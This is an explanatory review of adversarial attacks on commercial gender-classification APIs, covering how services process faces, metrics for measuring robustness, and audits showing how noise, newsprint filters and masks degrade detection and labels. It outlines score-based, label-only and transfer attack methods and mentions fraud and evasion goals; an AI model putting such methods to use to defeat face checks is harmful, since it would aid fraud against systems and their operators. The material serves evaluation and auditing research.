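# Adversarial robustness of commercial gender classifiers: the effect of black-box, gradient-based and spatial attacks

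## How a commercial gender classifier works and what an attacker can see

A gender classifier takes a picture of a face and outputs "male" or "female". Several cloud companies sell access to one as part of a facial-attribute API, a paid online service that accepts a photograph and estimates attributes such as gender, age or smile. Advertisers and shops use these services to describe their audiences, and social scientists have used them to estimate the gender of Twitter and Instagram users. The label is a guess based only on the person's appearance.

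The adversarial robustness of a commercial gender classifier is how well it keeps giving correct answers when someone alters a photograph to cause errors. The attacker may add random noise, add a faint pattern, or slightly rotate or shift the image without changing its colours. To find the pattern, the attacker either sends many queries and watches the returned score or uses the gradients of a known model. Most of these attacks are "black-box" when they target a commercial service, because the attacker can send pictures and read answers but cannot inspect the model. How much each attack can do depends on how the service processes a photograph and what it returns.

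### From photograph to label

An image sent to Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), must be a JPEG or a PNG, according to AWS's reference page for the *DetectFaces* call. If a JPEG carries the orientation tag that cameras write, Rekognition uses it to turn the picture upright. It does not correct the orientation of a PNG, or of a JPEG without the tag, so a sideways face may still be sideways when it enters the next stage.

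A face detector then searches the picture and draws a bounding box around each face, up to the 100 largest. According to AWS's *FaceDetail*, each box comes with a confidence value from 0 to 100 that it contains a face. The gender field has its own, separate "Confidence" value. AWS warns that the detector works best on frontal faces and may miss a face that is turned away or partly covered, in which case that face gets no gender label. Hive, a company that sells content-moderation models, also detects faces first and then classifies gender and age in an additional step, according to its *Demographic Attributes* documentation.

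Vendors publish less about what happens between the two steps. In the usual design, software locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, rotates and scales the face until the landmarks fall in standard positions, crops it, and resizes the crop to the fixed size that the network accepts. A misplaced landmark produces a crooked crop, so the network classifies a face framed unlike those in its training data. The AI company Clarifai's *Appearance Gender Classifer* (the company's spelling) works properly only on faces that the customer has already cropped. Clarifai cautions that it may do badly on blurry images or on faces smaller than about 50 by 50 pixels.

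The crop goes into a neural network. Clarifai's is a ResNet34, a 34-layer network that the company trained on crops of 224 by 224 pixels. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers respond to larger shapes. The last layer outputs a score. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained open classifiers for their experiments in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. The last layer of these classifiers is a single sigmoid unit, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Values above one half normally mean one gender and values below it the other.

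The cut-off does not have to be one half. In a 2015 evaluation of gender-classification software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considered a system that has to verify that a person is female. If the operator wants its "female" answers to be right 99% of the time, the system will reject about 10% of actual women. Some services also allow for no answer. For example, the vendor SkyBiometry omits an attribute from the response when its software cannot determine the value.

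An altered photograph can therefore cause an error in the detector, the crop, the network or the cut-off, but the customer sees only a wrong or missing label.

### Which services return a score

Rekognition returns gender only when a customer requests it by name or requests all attributes, and it gives both a value and a confidence. Tencent Cloud works the same way. Its *DetectFaceAttributes*, updated on 27 May 2026, lists gender among the attributes, and its *Face attribute information* defines each attribute as a type plus a probability between 0 and 1.

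The evidence on other vendors is less direct. Baidu documents gender as a male-or-female string that the customer must request. A Go programming library listed on pkg.go.dev parses Baidu's responses into a gender type and a gender probability, so a score very likely comes with the label. Alibaba Cloud appears to return the label without one. Its *RecognizeFace* service covers gender, age, expression, glasses and hats, along with a quality score for the picture. In the sample response in *阿里云视觉智能开放平台*, a tutorial for the company's vision platform, gender is given only as the code 0.0.

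Face++, a Chinese face-analysis service, returns attributes for the five largest faces in a picture, according to its *Face Attributes*. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021), an audit of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, recorded only Male or Female from all three. But Amazon also returns a confidence, so the audit does not show whether Face++ returns one. Clarifai's classifiers usually return a probability for each possible answer, and its gender model probably does too.

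| Service | Gender answer | Score with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Male or Female | Yes |
| Tencent Cloud | Coded type | Yes, 0 to 1 |
| SkyBiometry | Male or female | Yes, a whole number |
| Baidu | Male or female | Very likely |
| Clarifai | Female or male appearance | Probably |
| Face++ | Male or Female | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba Cloud (RecognizeFace) | Numeric code | None in the sample response |

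Google and Microsoft have left this market. In 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would stop labelling people as "man" or "woman" and would use "person" instead. Google still sells face detection, but the attributes in Google Cloud's *detecting faces* include emotion and headwear, not gender. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender from its Azure Face service, and it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using the attribute. A copy of a later version of the reference, Microsoft's *Face Detection Operations*, lists gender and emotion as "retired" on the grounds that misuse of such inferences can expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

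Several of the best-known experiments tested Microsoft, and since the withdrawal nobody can repeat them on the live product. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) still names Microsoft among the companies whose products include gender classification.

### Accuracy on unaltered photographs

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images whose gender label the system gets right, and it is the baseline for measuring an attack's effect. In the first widely read measurement, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

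Vendors then released new versions. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) assembled CelebSET, 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, and ran it through three services in October 2019. Microsoft got the gender right in 99.94% of cases, Amazon in 99.75% and Clarifai in 85.97%. Microsoft and Amazon had been publicly audited for gender classification, but Clarifai had not. Clarifai's accuracy was 19.1 points higher for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Age estimates from Amazon and Microsoft still differed by about 29 points between the best-served and worst-served groups, so Raji and colleagues suspect that companies fix only the task that outsiders audit.

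A score near 100% depends a good deal on the pictures used. When Jaiswal and colleagues repeated the CelebSET test, Amazon and Microsoft scored within a point of their earlier results. They also tested 7,000 images from FairFace, a collection of ordinary Flickr snapshots, and Microsoft labelled only 80% correctly. Its detector found a face in just 5,717 of them. If the 80% is a share of all 7,000 images, as the wording suggests, Microsoft was right about 98% of the time when it found a face, and nearly all of the shortfall came from faces it missed. Amazon and Face++ found faces in almost 99% of the same images.

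Commercial gender classifiers can be less accurate for some groups even on good studio portraits. On the Chicago Face Database, which has standard lighting and a white background, Jaiswal and colleagues found that Face++ was 21 points less accurate for Black women than for the groups it classified best. The gap was about 8 points for Amazon and 1 for Microsoft.

Newer measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover open models, which anyone can download, and should not be treated as results for commercial products. Bahiru and colleagues trained a small network on UTKFace, a common public dataset, and it recognised 92.5% of Black men as male but only 55% of Black women as female. When trained on a more balanced dataset, the same network classified 73.5% of Black men and 72.1% of Black women correctly. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 artificial faces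 and ran them through three popular open classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace. The classifiers made far more errors on women's faces than on men's, especially when the prompt had asked for a negative trait such as "untrustworthy". An error in this study means only that the label differed from the gender in the prompt.

The page *age gender race prediction*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the developer of a rival model, compares the same three models on real faces. It reports accuracies on UTKFace of 91.5% for InsightFace, 78.4% for FairFace and 69.9% for DeepFace. The rival model scored 97.3%, but its developer had tuned it on other images from that dataset, so its lead means little. The spread among the other three is more informative, and is a reason not to quote a single accuracy for open gender classifiers.

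All these systems assign each face to one of two classes. AWS states in its documentation for the *Gender* field that the prediction concerns the physical appearance of a face in one image and is unsuitable for determining gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom Rekognition might label female. The company recommends the feature for aggregate statistics and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial services on photographs of people of diverse genders. The services performed worse on transgender people and, with only two classes, could not classify non-binary people correctly. Raji and colleagues object to the task itself and argue that even a correct label can do harm.

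Having only two labels simplifies the attacker's task. In a system with a thousand labels, altering a picture so that it gets any wrong label is a different task from altering it to get a particular wrong label. Here the two tasks are the same, because there is only one wrong label.

### Altered images and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is usually too small to affect how a person would judge the input. Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let f be the classifier. An altered image x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, a limit called the perturbation budget.

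Most of the literature measures the distance with either the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. If an attacker changes the brightness values of a three-pixel grey picture from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the changes are +3, −4 and 0. The L-infinity norm is the largest change, ignoring its sign, which here is 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which here is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.

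The two norms hardly differ for three pixels, but on a real photograph they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. If an attacker changes every value by 4, the picture looks almost untouched, the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is about 1,552. If the attacker instead changes one value by 255, the picture has a single odd-coloured dot and both norms are 255. The faint change is therefore smaller by L-infinity but larger by L2, so a budget in one norm can't be converted into an equivalent budget in the other. Either figure must also be read with its brightness scale, because many papers divide brightness by 255, which turns a change of 4 into 0.016. Rotations and shifts can alter nearly every pixel value without making the picture look damaged, so for these researchers limit the angle or distance instead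 of either norm.

People who might alter a photograph have different goals. Someone protecting their privacy can accept a wrong label or no label, so defeating the face detector is enough. A fraudster trying to pass a check that admits only women needs the detector to find the face and the classifier to label it "female". An auditor wants to measure error rates over many images, and may care most about which groups the errors affect.

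Images are also often degraded without an attacker. Jaiswal and colleagues list the grainy filters of photo-sharing apps, surveillance cameras with dirty lenses or too much zoom, and scans of old newspaper pictures. They imitated each with a standard filter in the free image editor GIMP. They call the results adversarial, although the stricter use of the word requires a search for the particular noise that would fool the classifier, which nobody did here.

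### Four levels of access

How well a search can go depends on what the attacker learns from each attempt.

An attacker who has the model can compute gradients, which give, for every pixel in a single calculation, the direction and rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is a white-box attack, and it is possible against InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace because their files are public. Customers of a commercial API can't compute these gradients because they don't have the model, but a vendor may disclose part of its design. For example, Clarifai's use of a ResNet34 is public, so anyone can train a similar network.

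In a score-based attack, the attacker can't see the model but uses its confidence scores to find changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Suppose Rekognition returns "Male, 93" for a photograph, then "Male, 91" after the attacker changes a few pixels. The label is the same, but the score has fallen, so the attacker keeps the change and tries another. In a two-way classifier the two scores normally add up to 100, so the label flips once the score for "male" drops below 50. These attacks cost money because the vendor charges for queries, and they take time because AWS rejects requests that exceed a customer's throughput limit.

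If the service returns only the label, as Alibaba's RecognizeFace seems to, the attacker can't see the same small improvement, because the label stays "male" until the last step. A label-only attack therefore usually has to start with a heavily altered picture that already fools the system and work back towards the original, which tends to take more queries.

In the last position, the attacker gets no feedback. They pick a surrogate model that they own and can examine, compute an attack on it, and send the altered picture to the hidden target in the hope that the same change works there. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

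A person's access to the classifier depends on their situation as much as on the vendor. Anyone with an Amazon account can read Rekognition's gender score. Someone facing a kiosk built on Rekognition may see only whether a door opens. Someone who posts a photograph online and worries about who might analyse it later does not know which service to test against.

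## How robustness is measured

Any test of an attack compares how many photographs a gender classifier labels correctly before they are altered with how many it still labels correctly afterwards. Researchers turn these counts into several percentages, so figures from one experiment can seem to disagree.

### Accuracy, drop and success rate

Let N be the number of photographs in the test, C the number that the service labels correctly when they are unaltered, and A the number that it labels correctly after the attack. Let S be the number of initially correct photographs that the attack turns into errors. Then:

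- clean accuracy = C / N
- accuracy under attack = A / N
- drop = C / N − A / N, in percentage points
- relative drop = (C − A) / C
- attack success rate = S / C

Suppose a service labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly before an attack and 540 after it. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, a drop of 36 percentage points and a relative drop of 40%. The relative figure is useful when two groups start from different levels of accuracy. A fall from 99% to 79% and a fall from 70% to 50% are both drops of 20 percentage points, but the first group loses about 20% of its correct labels and the second loses nearly 29%.

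The success rate can't be calculated from C and A alone, because an alteration sometimes corrects a mistake. With only two labels, changing the label of a mislabelled face always corrects it. If 380 correct answers in the example became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right, the attack success rate is 380 / 900, or 42%.

Papers use other versions of this measure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that many papers require the original image to be correctly classified, while some count any image whose label changes. The second rule gives 400 / 1,000, or 40%. The formula in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides all errors after the attack by all images, which gives 460 / 1,000, or 46%. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) also divided by all images when they attacked the gender classifiers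 of Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. A face that a service would have mislabelled anyway can therefore count as a successful attack. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used only images that the model initially got right in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, to avoid inflating the rate.

Guo and colleagues also measure the number of queries and the size of the change. They prefer the median number of queries to the mean because a few images that need many queries can distort the mean. If five attacks succeed after 100, 150, 200, 300 and 9,250 queries, the mean is 2,000 but the median is 200. The median still has to be read alongside the success rate. In tests on general image labelling, Guo and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong label with two versions of their score-based attack, SimBA. One version needed a median of 4,854 queries but still failed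 on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the other needed a median of 7,038 and never failed.

The mean size of the change is the average distance between the original and altered images, usually measured in the L2 norm and over successful attempts only. Averaging only successes can understate the change needed, because it leaves out the difficult images on which the attack failed, which would have needed the largest changes. For attacks with no size limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean size of the change instead of a success rate.

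### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

Guo and colleagues give a formal definition of robustness. For an image x that a classifier f labels correctly as y, f is robust within radius ε if

f(x′) = y for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

One altered image with the wrong label disproves the claim that a classifier labels every image within the radius correctly. Proving the claim by trial would mean testing every such image, and there are far too many. For a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each brightness value by at most 4 whole steps allows up to 9^150,528 different images, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

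Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack works. Random trials are weak evidence of that. The researchers calculate that if one random alteration in a billion causes an error, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding one, whereas a guided search might find one quickly.

An attack can also fail because the tester stopped too early, chose a poor step size or used faulty software. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of one attack from different software libraries. The attack was an automated form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. The researchers scored each version by how close it came to the best result achieved by any attack in their collection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs, the attack scored 90.9%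 with one library and 26% with another. A tester using the second library would have greatly overestimated the models' robustness.

This has happened repeatedly with published defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) revisits thirteen of them and develops attacks suited to each to check whether the original evaluations were adequate. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), such tailored attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences from leading conferences and journals. An accuracy of 80% under attack therefore means that the worst-case accuracy on those images is at most 80%, and it could be zero.

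Mathematical proofs can give a firmer answer about robustness for some networks. But Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that proof methods often worked only on networks designed for them, and that each proof covered only the particular images tested.

For ordinary tests, they suggest checks that can expose a weak attack. A larger budget should raise the success rate, and a white-box attack should beat both random noise and attacks that don't use gradients. If an attack without gradients does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer guide the search well, although small changes that fool the model may still exist.

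Testers who try several attacks should also combine the results image by image. Suppose a service labels 1,000 photographs correctly, one attack fools it on 300 of them, and a second attack fools it on a different 300. Accuracy is 70% under either attack, but only 40% against someone who can try both.

### Missed faces and wrong labels

A commercial service can also fail by not finding the face. With one face in each photograph, let D be the number of faces that the detector finds. Then

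A / N = (D / N) × (A / D)

or, in words, end-to-end accuracy equals the detection rate times the accuracy on detected faces.

Two hypothetical services each find every face in 1,000 unaltered photographs and label 950 correctly. A tester then applies the same filter to all the photographs and sends them again.

| After the filter | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces found | 500 | 1,000 |
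| Correct labels | 450 | 450 |
| Wrong labels | 50 | 550 |
| No label | 500 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on detected faces | 90% | 45% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 45% | 45% |

Both services fall from 95% to 45%, but in different ways. Service A mostly returns nothing, though the labels it does return are still fairly reliable. Service B always returns a label, and it is wrong more often than right. Service A's failures help someone who wants to avoid classification, while a fraudster who needs a false "female" label would do better against Service B. Service A's vendor needs to improve its detector, and Service B's needs to improve its classifier.

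If a researcher leaves out the undetected faces, Service A appears to have lost only 5 points and Service B 50. Accuracy on detected faces can even rise under an attack. If the filter mainly keeps the service from detecting the dark or turned faces that the classifier used to get wrong, the remaining faces are easier, and the average improves even though no individual answer has improved. One remedy is to report the detection rate alongside the accuracy, and to compare labels only on faces that the service detected both before and after the change.

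Some services also withhold a gender label when confidence is low. For such systems, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on unattacked pictures against the threshold for withholding a label. Without this plot, a vendor could make its product look robust by having it withhold labels for most of the difficult pictures, including unattacked ones.

### What two labels do to the numbers

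On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, overall accuracy doesn't distinguish a coin toss from a broken classifier that labels everyone female. Both get about 50% of the labels right, but the broken classifier is right about every woman and wrong about every man. If women make up 70% of the set, the broken classifier scores 70%.

An attack that succeeds every time reduces accuracy to 0%, far below guessing. Plain noise rarely does this, because it mostly destroys information about the face and does not push the network towards the other label. On a balanced set, an accuracy near 50% suggests that the predictions no longer depend on the faces. At 0%, the predictions still depend completely on the faces but are always wrong, so anyone who knew about the attack could recover the right answers by swapping the two labels.

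Carlini and colleagues' guide recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is 50% for a gender classifier, once the distortion is large enough. But a guided attack that stalls at 50% has probably destroyed the image without finding a change that leads the classifier to the other label, so the tester should try a better search method before calling the result a worst case.

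A gender classifier can return only one wrong label, so an untargeted attack, which aims for any error, is the same as a targeted attack, which aims for a chosen error. Mao and colleagues measured the two separately for general image labelling, where a service can return many labels at once. For gender the two rates were the same, so they reported how often attacks caused men to be labelled "female" and how often they caused women to be labelled "male". The equivalence holds only when the service returns a label. If undetected faces count as errors, an untargeted attack can also succeed by preventing detection, but a targeted attack can't.

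### Why one percentage is not enough

A drop in accuracy to 30% means little without the perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Without that limit, an attacker could replace a man's photograph with a woman's and count it as a successful attack.

An attack that queries the service also needs a query limit, because an accuracy of 30% after 500 queries is a more serious weakness than 30% after 50,000. Guo and colleagues set both limits. Their attacker tries to lower the score for the correct label while keeping the L2 change below a fixed radius and using at most B queries. Readers also need to know which photographs the tester used and whether undetected faces counted as errors.

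The type of attack matters just as much. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) tested systems that match faces to identities rather than classify gender. One gradient-based attack made the winning system's matches fail in 14% of attempts, while an attack that altered the most significant bits of the pixel values did so in 82%. The overall success rate for attacks on that system was 31%, which doesn't show how much the rate varied between attacks.

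Even with a single attack, the choice of budget can decide the result. The remedy is to plot accuracy against budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build such a curve from the smallest successful change that an attack finds for each image. Call this distance d(x), and set it to 0 for an image that the model already mislabels. Then

accuracy at budget ε = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N.

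An image's distance is the size of the smallest change found that makes the classifier mislabel it. If five images have distances of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, clean accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 60% at a budget of 1, 40% at 2, 20% at 4 and 0% at 8. Extra queries may find smaller changes, which can only lower the curve of accuracy against budget. Scionis and colleagues use this to save work. If a candidate model's curve after a short test is already below a rival's curve after a full test, the tester can stop, because more queries cannot raise the candidate's curve.

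They also found that rankings at one budget are unstable. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defended models moved by at least five places. The model that ranked first under L-infinity fell into the bottom half under the other norms. These were open models for labelling objects, and the testers had full access to them, so the numbers do not carry over to commercial gender classifiers. A tester who sees only a commercial classifier's score can still use the method by recording the size of the change and the number of queries at each success, and drawing one curve for each.

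Because curves are harder to compare than single numbers, some researchers summarise a curve by the area beneath it. Cinà and colleagues warn that this area depends on clean accuracy, so it isn't a fair way to compare models whose clean accuracy differs.

### Small samples, changing models and uneven groups

Commercial services charge for use, so test samples are often small. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage p measured on n images is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). With 200 images and an accuracy of 50%, the margin is 7 points in either direction. For 100 men or 100 women measured separately, it is nearly 10 points. An attack that fails on all 200 images could still have a true success rate of about 1.5%.

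The drop in accuracy can be measured more precisely than these margins suggest if the tester sends the same photographs before and after the attack. Suppose 180 of 200 labels are correct before the attack, which then makes 10 of those wrong and 2 of the wrong ones right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, from 90% to 86%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of about 6.4 points, so the drop could be chance. Counting the labels that changed in each direction gives a margin of about 3.3 points, so the drop looks real.

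To test gender classification, Mao and colleagues altered each of 200 photographs, half of men and half of women, with 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack. The resulting 36,000 images are plenty for comparing attacks with each other, but they come from only 200 originals. If those were unusually easy to classify, every combination would look weaker than it is.

A commercial model may also change between two tests, or during one. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that its service continues to learn from new data. If a researcher measures clean accuracy in March and accuracy under attack in June, an update could cause part of the drop, or hide it. It is safer to send the original and altered versions close together, in mixed order, and to repeat some of the originals at the end. If the repeated originals get different labels or scores, the model has probably changed. Carlini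 and colleagues ask researchers to publish the tested model so that others can repeat the work. Nobody outside the vendor can do that for a commercial service, so researchers have to rely on test dates and saved responses instead.

The results also need a breakdown by group. Mao and colleagues found that, on average, Baidu was more robust than Alibaba to attacks that changed women's labels to "male", but less robust to attacks that changed men's labels to "female". Amazon was the most robust in both directions. An overall average would not show that the order of Baidu and Alibaba depends on the gender of the person photographed. The same is true of skin tone and age, where clean accuracy already differs, so results need a breakdown by these too, but each division shrinks the sample. A test of 1,000 photographs split equally among eight groups has 125 in each, with a margin of error of up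 to 9 percentage points, so it can detect a gap of 20 points between groups but not one of 5.

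## What noise, filters and masks do to commercial gender predictions

The simplest attack on a gender classifier is to damage the photograph without knowing anything about the classifier. Anyone can do this with free software and without sending any queries. The results also serve as a baseline for guided attacks, which are useful only if they do better than random damage.

### The filters and their settings

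Most of the evidence on commercial services comes from two audits led by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. Jaiswal and colleagues published the first at a 2022 conference on web and social media. It covers Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. The second, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024), tested the same three services and two open models.

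The audits altered the images in five ways. RGB noise adds a random amount to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, which makes the picture look grainy. The amounts follow a bell curve, so most are small and a few are large. Spread swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen one nearby, so the colours stay the same but edges turn jagged. Newsprint replaces smooth shading with a grid of dots, as in an old newspaper. Greyscale removes the colour. For the mask, a program draws a blue N95 mask over the nose and mouth.

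In the 2022 audit, Jaiswal and colleagues set RGB noise to 0.5 on GIMP's scale for CelebSET and FairFace, whose images are 128 and 224 pixels wide, respectively. They used 0.8 for the Chicago Face Database, whose portraits measure 2,444 by 1,718 pixels. The Spread filter moved pixels by up to 8 positions in CelebSET and FairFace and up to 50 in the Chicago portraits. They applied the Newsprint filter, with dots 20 pixels wide, only to the Chicago portraits because it distorted the smaller images too heavily.

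These changes are easy to see. The researchers found that at higher settings, people could not recognise the faces in the small images either. Neither audit gives the size of the change in the L2 or L-infinity norm, so the published figures can't be compared with those for attacks with a perturbation budget.

### Missing faces in small, grainy pictures

The audit's first striking result concerns face detection.

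| Faces found | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET, unaltered (1,600 images) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,590 |
| CelebSET, spread | 1,549 | 1,534 | 1,552 |
| CelebSET, RGB noise | 20 | 318 | 683 |
| FairFace, unaltered (7,000 images) | 6,903 | 6,918 | 5,717 |
| FairFace, spread | 6,855 | 6,764 | 5,647 |
| FairFace, RGB noise | 6,229 | 2,461 | 2,163 |

Spread did little harm. On CelebSET, gender accuracy was at least 99% for unaltered images and still at least 92% after spread.

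Jaiswal and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.5% for Amazon under RGB noise. That can't be exactly right, because 1.5% of 1,600 images is 24 correct labels, and Amazon detected only 20 faces, which limits its accuracy to 1.25%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. The percentage must refer to all images, with missed faces counted as errors, because 1.5% of the 20 detected faces would be less than one face. On that basis, missed faces alone limit accuracy under RGB noise to about 20% for Face++ and 43% for Microsoft.

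With the same noise setting, Amazon still found 89% of the faces in FairFace. That was by far the best result of the three services, although Amazon was the worst at finding noisy faces in CelebSET. A company that chose a service based on the CelebSET results would have picked Microsoft, which found the fewest noisy faces in FairFace. FairFace images contain about three times as many pixels as CelebSET images, which may explain part of the difference, but the audit did not test the effect of image size separately.

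### Missed faces at Microsoft, wrong labels at Amazon

On FairFace, RGB noise reduced gender accuracy by 66.26 points for Face++, 51.45 for Microsoft and more than 40 for Amazon. Dividing end-to-end accuracy by the detection rate gives the accuracy on detected faces, which helps separate losses due to missed faces from those due to wrong gender predictions. The audit doesn't publish this split, so the last two rows of the table below are calculated from its figures.

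The calculation assumes that accuracy on FairFace is a share of all 7,000 images, as on CelebSET. The Chicago results support this. The largest gap between two groups there is 93.27 points, which matches 97/104, and the set contains 104 Black women. Face++ missed many faces in that test, so the researchers evidently divided by everyone in the group, including those whose faces it missed.

It also assumes the drops are in percentage points. If Microsoft's 51.45% were a relative drop, the service would have returned about 2,719 correct labels for 2,163 detected faces, which is impossible. The clean accuracies come from the 2024 paper by Jaiswal and colleagues. Both papers give the same gaps between men and women, to two decimal places, for all three services on unaltered portraits of multiracial Americans and of people in India, so the later paper seems to reuse the first audit's measurements.

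| FairFace | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end accuracy, unaltered | 92.1% | 90.8% | 80.0% |
| End-to-end accuracy, RGB noise | under 52.1% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| Detection rate, unaltered | 98.6% | 98.8% | 81.7% |
| Detection rate, RGB noise | 89.0% | 35.2% | 30.9% |
| Accuracy on detected faces, unaltered | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Accuracy on detected faces, RGB noise | under 59% | 70% | 92% |

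Microsoft lost about 3,600 correct labels and 3,554 detected faces, so nearly all of its loss came from the detector. When it found a face, it usually still got the gender right. Amazon lost more than 2,800 correct labels but only 674 detected faces. Half the people in the sample are women, so its labels for the faces it found were little more accurate than random guesses. Face++ failed at both detection and gender classification.

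The 92% for Microsoft may overstate how well its classifier performs, because the faces it still labeled despite the noise were probably the easier ones. Even so, the noise mostly helps people avoid a label from Microsoft and get a false one from Amazon.

### Dots on studio portraits

RGB noise barely affected gender accuracy on the Chicago portraits, even at the higher setting of 0.8, probably because of the pictures' resolution. A service normally shrinks a large picture before its network processes it, which averages neighbouring pixels, so independent random errors partly cancel. Shrinking by a factor of four in each direction averages 16 old pixels into each new one and cuts the noise to about a quarter of its strength. A newsprint dot 20 pixels wide would still be 5 pixels wide after the same shrinking, so the dot pattern would survive.

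Newsprint reduced accuracy by at least 40 points for both Amazon and Face++, which had scored about 97% and 93% on the unaltered portraits. Face++ found only 423 of the 597 faces. Amazon found them all, so its entire loss came from wrong labels. Microsoft also found every face but lost little accuracy, so the gap between Microsoft and Amazon came from gender classification rather than face detection.

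Jaiswal and colleagues repeated the test on two small extensions of the database, 88 portraits of multiracial Americans and 142 of people in India. The accuracy of Amazon and Face++ again fell by at least 40 percentage points under the newsprint filter. Face++ got only about 20% of the multiracial set right.

### The cricketer audit

For the 2024 audit, Jaiswal and colleagues collected 6,579 portraits of professional cricketers from a sports website, cropped them to 200 by 256 pixels and named the set FARFace. They placed players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa in the "Global North" and those from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies in the "Global South", noting that most players in the first group have lighter skin and most in the second darker skin. They applied greyscale, spread, the mask and two strengths of RGB noise to each portrait. The open models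 were DeepFace and Libfaceid, a smaller face-analysis library.

On unaltered portraits, Microsoft had the highest accuracy, 98.2%, and Libfaceid the lowest, 87.5%. But men make up 86% of the portraits, so always answering "male" would score nearly as well as Libfaceid. The table below therefore gives accuracy for men and women separately. It combines the paper's regional figures, weighted by the number of players in each region and rounded.

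| Accuracy on men / women (%) | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99 / 90 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 78 | 100 / 56 |
| Greyscale | 99 / 91 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 59 |
| Spread | 98 / 89 | 98 / 88 | 95 / 80 | 100 / 40 |
| RGB noise, 0.3 | 95 / 82 | 93 / 84 | 70 / 79 | 100 / 34 |
| RGB noise, 0.5 | 78 / 72 | 69 / 66 | 36 / 52 | 100 / 11 |
| Mask | 96 / 72 | 51 / 46 | 87 / 69 | 97 / 35 |

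Strong RGB noise was again the most damaging filter for Amazon and Face++. It reduced Face++'s overall accuracy to 38%, the lowest in the audit. The mask was worse for Microsoft, whose accuracy fell to about 50% for both sexes. This could mean that its detector missed half of the masked faces or that its classifier was guessing. The paper does not report how many faces each service detected, so detection failures can't be separated from classification errors.

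Across the filters, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was less than 3 points for the open models and 8 to 23 points for the commercial services. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the commercial services are less robust, but the separate figures for men and women undermine that conclusion. Under the stronger RGB noise, the overall accuracy of DeepFace, an open model, fell only from about 94% to 87%, while its accuracy on women fell from 56% to 11%. Its overall accuracy stayed high because it labels nearly everyone "male" and most cricketers in the set are men.

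Greyscale caused few additional errors, except that Face++ mislabelled more women. The researchers included it to remove the influence of skin tone, but the filter removes only hue, and a greyscale photograph still shows whether skin is light or dark. It therefore did not consistently narrow the gap between women from the two regions, which fell from 13 points to 8 for Amazon but widened slightly for Microsoft and Face++.

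### When noise favours one label

In the cricketer audit, noise sometimes raised accuracy, even though it destroys information. With the weaker RGB noise, Face++'s accuracy on women from the Global South rose from 61.25% to 69.11%, while its accuracy on men from the Global North fell from 99.33% to 59.77%.

Missed faces could explain some of the fall for men, but not the rise for women. The noise must have changed some women's labels from "male" to "female". It would have changed some men's labels to "female" too, making them wrong.

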